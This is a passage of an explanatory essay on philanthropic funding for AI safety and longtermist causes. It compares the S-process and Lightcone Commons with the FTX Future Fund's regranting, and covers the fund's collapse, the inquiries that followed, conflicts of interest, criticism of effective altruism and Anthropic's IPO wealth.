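The split is meant to discourage donors from waiting for someone else to give. Without it, Chloe might say nothing about the course and wait for Dev to pay the full $300,000. She would have $100,000 left for something else, and the forecasting group would get $100,000 less. Lightcone Commons describes this as a general problem in charity, where donors would rather be last to fund a good project, while investors want to be first into a good company. Chloe could still leave the course off her list, so the method relies on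 honesty. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, conceded that people could game the system somewhat but thought it would be obvious if they did.

The laboratory got everything Chloe wanted for it, although Dev gave it nothing. The S-process allows this by design. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* explains that the process generally favours projects that excite at least one adviser over those that everybody finds acceptable. The Future Fund's regranting had the same aim and the same weakness, since a harmful project might need only one person's support, although Future Fund staff could refuse such a grant. In the S-process, a critic can argue with the other advisers, and the asterisk publicly marks any objection that remains, though no grant in the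 second round of 2022 received one.

Evaluators are short of time under both methods. Mowshowitz wrote that the 2026 round left advisers with over 200 applications even after an initial filter, and that the process "was clearly breaking down". Advisers were supposed to spend about 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. He regularly spent much longer and still felt short of time.

### When a donor stops paying

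All four funders depended on rich people to some degree, so the difference for grantees was how much each funder promised before it had the money to pay. The Future Fund made multi-year commitments that depended on one company, and an estimated $90 million of them went unpaid when that company failed.

Open Philanthropy also relied mainly on one couple for its money, but the couple still had their fortune after FTX collapsed in November 2022. It still paused most new longtermist commitments. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had warned that with so many more projects looking for money, it would have to support a smaller share of them. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced the end of the pause in January 2023. Applicants were therefore delayed by about two months and then faced a higher standard, so some who would once have received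 grants did not.

Small, short grants limited the damage at the Long-Term Future Fund. Between January 2022 and April 2023, its managers recommended $13 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million, or 94%. The Future Fund seems to have paid roughly 44% of its commitments, though the comparison is imprecise because it had been open for only a few months and owed many later instalments. Still, a student who has received all of a $20,000 grant is in a much safer position than a laboratory waiting for the second year of a three-year grant.

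The Survival and Flourishing Fund made grants in rounds. Applications for its second round of 2022 closed on 30 August, and it planned to distribute the money by the end of November (*SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2022). If Tallinn had lost his fortune that winter, there might have been no next round, but few grantees would have been waiting for money the fund had already promised. The disadvantage is that an organisation financed this way has to keep reapplying and can't easily offer anyone a three-year contract.

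### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

By 2026 all three other funders had either outgrown their 2022 size or stopped. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, over twice as much as the year before. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, although a single $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which finds effective global health charities, may account for half. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, the AI research organisation that Timaeus joined, which was about as much as the Future Fund had committed in total by September 2022.

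The Survival and Flourishing Fund also grew. It organised $33 million of giving in 2023, twice its 2022 total, and $35 million in 2025. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to a copy of its announcement on the grant directory Granted AI.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided in 2026 to close it. Few others funded AI safety work when the fund began, but by 2026 several had programmes for research, policy and career changes, and the managers felt they could do more good elsewhere. The manager who announced the closure, speaking only for himself, gave two more reasons that are relevant to how to give away large sums.

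One was about expertise. Many people in the field believed that it needed more hours of grantmaking to handle the money coming from AI companies. He thought it more often lacked people who notice important things that others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to become such a person. His fund had relied on grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. In 2023 the former manager who criticised the fund's personal networks had argued that it should instead hire people with more time and less expertise. Both could be right about different grants, because a newcomer with time may be better at checking a stranger's references but worse than a busy researcher at recognising an unusual idea.

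The other reason was legal. Some of the grants he valued most went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. These took up a lot of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had become the fund's legal home, and over the years he had come to consider fewer of them. The Future Fund had made similar grants quickly and in large numbers.

The centre has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. It accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals, but only for work related to powerful AI. The old fund's managers did not pass on its name, because they thought its reputation belonged to the people who had earned it. They planned to give about a quarter of the remaining money to the new fund and distribute the rest mainly through Lightcone Commons.

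### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, whose software the Survival and Flourishing Fund already used, opened Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026. The platform lets many donors use the S-process together. Habryka expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. His provisional list included $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and at least $5 million from two anonymous people. These were tentative plans at the launch, and donors were free to change them. By mid-November the first round's grants had been decided and a report on them posted.

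Once donors approve the final allocation, they have two months to send the money. The platform bars anyone who fails to pay from all later rounds and tries to find replacement funding for the affected grantees. This rule addresses the kind of failure to pay that stranded the Future Fund's recipients, though a ban would have little effect on a bankrupt donor.

Donors can also give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. This resembles the Future Fund's regranting, except that a later funding round can replenish the grantor's budget. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 in September, and the October round awards it $50,000. The first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round awards the project nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to give next time, unless a donor tops up the budget.

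The Future Fund had planned to review its regrants in October 2022 but never did. Under this arrangement, a second group reviews the early grants within months. But the review measures whether grantmakers agree, not what the grants achieve, so it may penalise someone who finds a good project that nobody else understands.

Advisers on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. In the example with Ana and Ben, Dev would earn $12,000 and Chloe $6,000. Dev would earn more because the donors trusted him with more money, regardless of how the projects turn out. Most advisers are publicly named, unlike the Future Fund's regrantors, so donors and applicants can judge them by what they have written and supported before. The advisers include Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

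Advisers can ignore applications outside their own fields, which should ease the overload that Mowshowitz described. The platform's staff first read every application and rate it from one to five stars. A reader asked Habryka whether those ratings would influence where the money went. At the Future Fund, about nine in ten open-call grants went to the fifth of applications with the highest first scores. If busy advisers start with the five-star applications, a few staff could have a similar influence without directing any money themselves.

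Lightcone Commons is slower than the Future Fund was. Applicants to its first round waited two months after the deadline for a decision, and some had applied well before the deadline. Habryka hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and decide within two or three weeks, which would be close to the speed of the Future Fund's 2022 open call.

Some of the Future Fund's grantees now help fund other projects. Lightcone runs the Lightcone Commons platform, where Ought sponsors a fund for projects that help people reason better (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*).

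### Another sudden fortune

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company had already pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. If the company's pledge covers 5% of the whole company, it was worth $75 billion at that valuation, more than 450 times everything the Future Fund committed.

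Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion annually, four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Much of that may go to causes unrelated to the long-term future, but four rounds of Lightcone Commons at $25 million each would distribute only 0.25% of the $40 billion.

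The people with this money face the same problem as the Future Fund's team did in 2022. Mowshowitz expects most of them to be very busy and to know little about the fields they want to support. Without help, he thinks, they will favour safe and familiar charities, hand their money to cautious institutions or fall for people who are good at asking for it. They may also give nothing for years. The Future Fund responded to this problem by giving money quickly through a large group of trusted individuals. In late November, Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022".

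Wealth held in Anthropic shares is less likely to disappear suddenly than Bankman-Fried's was. His was mostly tied to his own private companies, while Anthropic's shares are publicly traded and belong to many people. But those people would all lose money at once if investors lost confidence in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

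Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would reduce a $75 billion pledge to $15 billion. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had a lot of their money in AI, in which case having several donors would protect grantees less than it seems to. Another person he consulted thought the loss might matter less than it sounds, because a crash would probably mean that AI was progressing more slowly and the money was needed less urgently.

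Young worried more about whether anyone was checking the donors. He thought Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own founders before 2022, however awkward that would have been. Lightcone Commons asks its advisers to do basic checks on the groups they recommend, but Young thought there was too little capacity to investigate donors. He said he would welcome applications from investigative journalists.

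## Inquiries, testimony and criticism

Two organisations turned down the Future Fund's money months before FTX failed. The fund had offered MITRE $485,000 in May 2022 and Our World in Data $7.5 million in July. Bloomberg News asked both in November why they had declined, and neither would give a reason.

The refusals are weak evidence that anybody had spotted a fraud, though they look shrewd now. Our World in Data said only that it had been carrying out due diligence and had decided not to go ahead. A charity might refuse money from a cryptocurrency fortune because of the terms, the volatility of the funds or the effect on its reputation. Still, at least one prospective recipient was vetting the fund before deciding whether to take its money.

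### Should the team have seen the danger?

Investors in FTX with far greater resources, including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, also missed the fraud. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* sets out a related defence, that the Centre for Effective Altruism lacked the expertise to weigh the warning signs and that investigating a businessman is a job for journalists, regulators and the police.

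MacAskill, who had advised the fund, later weakened the defence that investors had also missed the fraud. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), he wrote that nobody should expect venture capitalists to be especially good at detecting fraud, because it is often not in their interest. A venture capital firm can also lose its whole investment in one company and make it back on others, whereas the Future Fund depended on one group of donors. A reader of *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill's first response to the collapse, objected that the fund's leaders knew more about Bankman-Fried himself than investors did, even though investors knew more about finance.

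In early 2018 the trading firm Alameda was losing money, and its managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, reported that Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about him. According to TIME's sources, they said he was dishonest, resisted normal business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In a document prepared before they confronted him, the managers accused him of "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results.

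None of these warnings described the fraud that destroyed FTX. FTX did not exist in 2018, prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, and the early employees who spoke to TIME said they had not foreseen anything on that scale.

MacAskill said he had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and would rather double down than accept a lower return. He had also believed the people who left Alameda and predicted it would fail. When Alameda and FTX became hugely successful, he concluded that either the critics had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured. The main investor in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. In 2022, people who had once complained about Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, recommended grants for it, accepted a grant from it or kept much of their wealth on FTX.

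This explains why MacAskill stopped expecting the business to fail, but it is a poor answer to the complaints about honesty, because a company's profits do not show that its chief executive tells investors the truth. One commenter under his post pointed out that staying on good terms with FTX meant staying close to its money, so the critics' return is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. However, one of the former employees wrote in March 2023 that six months earlier they would have called Bankman-Fried miserable to work under, but not obviously worse than other successful business people.

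The team could have seen that its money might disappear without suspecting a crime. Another commenter, thinking of hacks and bad investments, estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers had a 10% chance each year of losing their funds, and lowered this to 5% in March 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customer funds within a year at 1.3%.

Suppose each figure was the yearly chance of the donor failing, and a grantee was waiting for a payment due in two years.

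| Yearly chance of failure | Chance that the payment arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 97% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 81% |

FTX could also have failed without its customers losing anything, so the real risk to grantees was probably higher than these forecasts imply. A 5% or 10% risk would have justified warning people with multi-year grants or paying more of the money at the start. An endowment would have helped if cryptocurrency prices had crashed, but would have given much less protection against creditors trying to recover stolen money.

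The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, observed that hardly anyone connected with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, and he therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risks in general. That inference is less convincing than the observation, because missing the fraud at FTX has little bearing on whether sequencing wastewater can detect a new virus. But a team that specialised in unlikely disasters could reasonably have planned for one in its own finances.

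At least one person raised part of the problem in time. In May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, a reader named Peter asked Beckstead whether putting "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name was a mistake, because a scandal at the company could hurt effective altruism. The question got no answer. It is better evidence than most later criticism because Peter wrote it before the collapse.

MacAskill thought that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a little, but that knowing how badly FTX was run would have helped much more. The company had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. A philosopher joining its foundation could have asked about all three without reading a balance sheet. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee argued for checks that happen by default, so that nobody has to decide whether a rumour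 is serious enough to investigate. Expecting the team to make such checks is fairer than expecting it to uncover the fraud. But honest answers might not have stopped anyone from taking the money, since many young companies have weak controls.

### Memories and documents

Accounts of these events need to be read carefully because many of the people giving them have something at stake. They may want credit for having warned about Bankman-Fried, or want to explain why they did nothing when they were warned.

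Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay during a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill said in a podcast interview that he did not remember any threat. He said he had contacted the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He recalled a heated conversation about a different issue, which one commenter found hard to believe. It is difficult to choose between the two accounts without a record from the time.

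People have already corrected some recollections by checking written records. The commenter who had estimated the risk to FTX customers first remembered predicting that investors might lose everything but customers would not. They then checked a log and found they had predicted customer losses too. Others had claimed that the 2018 walkout was about $4 million that Bankman-Fried had misplaced and would not disclose to investors. One of the people who resigned checked the managers' agenda for the meeting and found no such item, though others may still have left for that reason.

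Logs, agendas and emails from before November 2022 deserve more weight than interviews given afterwards, as do admissions that make the speaker look worse. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) accuses MacAskill and others of lying when they described Bankman-Fried's way of life as modest. MacAskill says he believed what he said, including his praise for Bankman-Fried's Corolla. But he admits that he had visited the luxury complex where Bankman-Fried lived and knew about the $30 million penthouse. He had accepted Singh's explanation that suitable housing was scarce in the Bahamas and noted that ten people shared the penthouse. His admission supports the charge that the public picture was incomplete, but it does not show that he meant to deceive anyone.

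MacAskill's silence is even harder to interpret, because his lawyers advised him against speaking publicly. He had a blog post ready by March 2023, but by then a law firm was investigating the matter for Effective Ventures and worried that his account would influence other witnesses. He recalled its lawyers saying that they might resign if he published the post. By the time he spoke in April 2024, Bankman-Fried's trial was over and many details were public. The delay protected the investigation, but it also gave him and everyone else more time to revise their memories.

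### What the investigations covered

The law firm, Mintz, conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Effective Ventures reported that Mintz had found no evidence that any of the organization's employees, trustees or project leaders knew about the fraud. The finding covers Beckstead and MacAskill, who were both trustees, but not the Future Fund's staff as a group.

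Effective Ventures published none of the details, because it did not want to reveal confidences or give up legal privilege. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding, although it agrees with what TIME's sources said. The finding is also narrow, because people who were unaware of the crime could still have ignored good reasons for caution. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern.

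Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American charity's board in 2023 over how the board and the movement's leaders had acted before and after the collapse. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she wrote that the investigation had mainly concerned the organisation's legal exposure. She wanted outsiders to investigate the movement's mistakes and publish the results. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* supported her call and noted that, as a former board member, she was unusually well placed to judge. According to the EA Forum, Tyrone-Jay Barugh had already proposed an independent investigator on 12 November 2022, the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

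The best argument against another inquiry is that it would find little of use. A commenter on Kagan's post expected boring results because rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and any clear evidence would have been more than a rumour. That argument is persuasive if the purpose is to find out who knew about the theft. But Kagan asked who heard which warnings and what they did next, and a public inquiry could have answered those questions even if nobody had suspected a crime.

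The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated Effective Ventures' British charity from December 2022 to May 2024. It examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had handled conflicts of interest. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties after FTX collapsed. They had set aside the charity's remaining FTX money, about £3.3 million and $300,000, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency that protected them against a money-laundering charge if they dealt with the money.

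The Commission also found that, as the charity grew, it had neither followed nor regularly reviewed its financial procedures, and that it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which fairly summarises the legal conclusion but leaves out these criticisms.

The Commission did not examine whether anyone should have foreseen FTX's failure, or how the Future Fund chose its grants. Its inquiry also covered only a small part of the money, because the British charity returned about $4.2 million to the FTX estate, or 16% of what the British and American charities repaid together.

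### Who held which posts

The fund's leaders had close ties to several of its largest recipients.

| Person | Role at the fund or foundation | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Main donor | Head of FTX; on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American arm until 2019 |
| Nick Beckstead | Chief executive | Trustee of Effective Ventures; adviser to Longview |
| William MacAskill | Unpaid adviser | Trustee of Effective Ventures; co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism; adviser to Longview; chair of the Global Priorities Institute's advisory board |
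| Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh | Major donors | Senior posts at Alameda or FTX |

MacAskill's role is less clear than the table suggests. He described himself as an unpaid adviser when he resigned, and the Charity Commission used the same words for one of the two trustees with FTX connections, but the EA Forum lists him among the five people who ran the fund. Both could be true, because an unpaid adviser to a very small team can have a lot of influence.

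TIME counted about $33 million for organisations connected to MacAskill, about a fifth of the $160 million the fund had committed. The Centre for Effective Altruism accounted for $13.9 million, Longview for $17.9 million and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for $1.2 million. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, gives a figure of roughly $36 million, which also includes fellowships and prizes at affiliated organisations.

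The strongest defence of these grants is that the field was small. Almost anyone with enough experience to run a large longtermist fund had already worked with the main organisations, so a rule against funding former colleagues would have excluded many of the obvious recipients. Open Philanthropy also supported Effective Ventures, which suggests that a funder without FTX's money might have made a similar choice. But Open Philanthropy was Beckstead's previous employer and part of the same small circle, so its support is only partly independent evidence.

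Overlaps this large made recusal rules important. Regrantors had to disclose personal connections, and Beckstead wrote in May 2022 that the fund had added a screening system partly to catch conflicts of interest. Neither his post nor the June update by Beckstead and colleagues describes a recusal rule for the fund's own staff or explains who decided on the roughly $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

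The British charity that received funding had a governing document that explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but it gave trustees and staff no formal training on the subject. Until October 2022, trustees did not have to declare potential conflicts when they joined. The Charity Commission found that it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for the foundation. After FTX collapsed, the other trustees excluded these two from decisions about the bankruptcy, and both later resigned.

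The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the foundation's money, or that anyone had acted against the charity's interests. Its inquiry did not cover the fund's side of the decision, where the risk is greater. Accepting a large gift is usually good for a charity, so a trustee who also works for the donor may do the charity no harm. But when choosing grants for the donor, the same person might favour a charity they help to run over a better one they do not know.

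### Delegating recommendations and giving up control

The Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, but its staff could refuse any grant they proposed. A regrantor's budget was only the amount they could recommend. One person who could recommend grants but had no budget said that the fund had approved 11 of their 21 proposals, which made up 32% of the total value they had proposed. People with budgets probably had a higher success rate, because the fund gave their judgement more weight.

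The fund would have had to transfer the money to regrantors or independent organisations before they chose recipients in order to give up control. Its $15 million grant to Longview came closest to this. When FTX failed in November 2022, regrantors could no longer use what remained of their budgets, while organisations that had already received their money had a chance of keeping it.

The veto gave some protection against a single regrantor backing a harmful project, but it also gave the final say to a few people whose judgement may have been no better than the regrantor's. The fund's arrangement was a sensible way to find ideas, but it offered little protection against a bad decision by the fund's leaders or the loss of the donor.

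Because the fund relied on one group of donors, it did not have to raise money and could commit $132 million in four months without persuading a committee of outside donors. These advantages made the weakness of depending on so few donors easy to accept. After the collapse, Effective Ventures decided to split the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects into separate organisations with their own boards. This reduces the number of conflicts that one trustee can have, but it does not give the projects more donors. A commenter under MacAskill's post thought that many organisations had become more dependent on Open Philanthropy since 2022.

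MacAskill came to regret holding so many positions. He was a trustee of a charity the fund supported, an adviser to the fund and effective altruism's best-known advocate, and after the collapse he found that each role limited what he could do in the others. He wished he had started expanding the charity's board and stepped down from it as early as 2017 or 2018.

### Does the movement fund itself?

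Jacob Davis argues in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) that effective altruism now mostly supports an insular group of people around the technology industry. His main evidence is Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025. By his count, nearly $490 million (58%) of its roughly $840 million in grants went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

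These percentages show which problems Coefficient Giving prioritises, but not who received the money. An AI safety grant might pay for a member of the movement or for a computer scientist with no connection to it. Davis's criticism depends on how many recipients are insiders, which a breakdown by cause does not measure.

The Future Fund's figures have the same problem. Building and serving the effective altruism movement accounted for 26% of the June total. The share that went to the movement's members was probably higher, because most of the open-call applications that interested the team came from them or from people already working in the fund's areas. But four biotechnology companies were due $16.6 million, so the fund was not just giving money to friends.

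Davis also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, because Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But a company's valuation mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn, so it is a poor measure of spending on safety. He argues more convincingly that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Neither argument fits the Future Fund well, because it made its decisions four years earlier, when the field had much less money.

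Defenders reply that a new field needs people before it can use much money. In 2022 a funder could not hire hundreds of experienced AI safety researchers, because there were not that many. Courses, conferences and small grants for students were a way to produce more. This is a good argument if the students eventually do research or policy work. If most of them instead recruit and train more students, the field can grow for years without making much progress on the problem.

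The Future Fund's team seems to have seen this danger. In June 2022 it asked the movement for proposals that were "less meta and more object-level", but its record was less consistent. On 10 May, Beckstead had answered complaints about lavish spending by saying that the FTX Foundation had "not actually done much community-building funding". By the end of June, effective altruism was the fund's largest area. That category covers more than community building, and the big grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism may have come between those dates. Even so, Beckstead's critics had noticed a real change in where the money was going.

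### The case against the fund's aim

Other critics object to effective altruism as a whole. Torres calls it "a dangerous cult" and argues that its idea of earning to give encouraged Bankman-Fried to put money ahead of moral integrity. Torres's evidence concerns the conduct of the movement's leaders. For example, Torres says Effective Ventures secretly bought an estate in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million to host conferences and parties.

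Such conduct is a reason to distrust particular people and institutions, but it does not settle whether reducing the risk of human extinction is a good use of charitable money.

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, published in October 2022, about a month before FTX collapsed, described the Future Fund's concerns as "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". It also reported a long-standing complaint that effective altruists prefer abstract mathematics to changing the structure of society.

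Counting future people can greatly change the estimated cost of saving a life, as an invented example shows. Suppose that $100 million of grants reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the grants save 8,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If we also count a trillion people who might live in the future, the grants save about a million lives on average, at roughly $100 each.

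Critics can reject the trillion figure because they do not think people who may never exist should count in this way, or the one-in-a-million figure because nobody can measure it. The second objection is harder for the fund to answer, since even a longtermist needs that number. Neither objection rules out every grant. For example, someone who rejects longtermism could still support a vaccine that works against new variants, because it would help people alive today.

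### What grantmakers say they learned

On 23 November 2026 Nathan Young asked readers of LessWrong which concrete mistakes people had made in the regranting of 2022 and which grants had done the most harm. The thread soon had five comments, all by Young or Austin Chen, and none named a harmful grant. Both men had a connection to the fund. The June 2022 update by Beckstead and colleagues had mentioned Young and Manifold Markets, which Chen co-founded, among the sources of interesting proposals. Their exchange gives the views of two well-informed people and should not be taken as the view of the whole field.

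Young had heard that some groups of friends began performing for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and without names, so they cannot show how common such behaviour was. The fund's rules might have missed this risk, because a regrantor could disclose a friendship and leave out an attraction. Young suggested stricter reporting, perhaps with prediction markets on whether each adviser to Lightcone Commons would fail to declare an important conflict of interest.

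Chen thought the worst errors were failures to act. If he is right, looking for bad grants will miss most of the problem, because grant lists omit projects that were never funded. He respected the reasons for keeping regrantors' names private but doubted that secrecy had worked. He also wanted a kind of court for the AI safety field to hear complaints and publish its verdicts and reasoning. Young worried that any reporting system might discourage people from speaking freely, but thought having none was also bad.

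Two months earlier, Manifund had tested some of these lessons by hiring Caroline Ellison. According to Chen and Carol, she began a work trial on 13 July 2026 and joined full-time on 10 August. She helped Manifund's users under the name "Carol" until the announcement on 11 September.

Chen had practical reasons for the decision. Ellison had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Manifund also publishes its code, data and finances, so outsiders can check much of its work, which nobody could do at FTX. Ellison had admitted her crimes and served her sentence, and refusing ever to employ someone who has done both would leave little room for rehabilitation.

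Critics also objected to how Chen had made the decision. A commenter called Electrace pointed out that many of Chen's reasons were personal, including his sense of debt to the Future Fund, and asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Chen apologised for the pseudonym, calling it a "minor deception", but still thought it had been the right choice. For two months, users and donors who might have objected to Ellison's involvement had no way of knowing about it.
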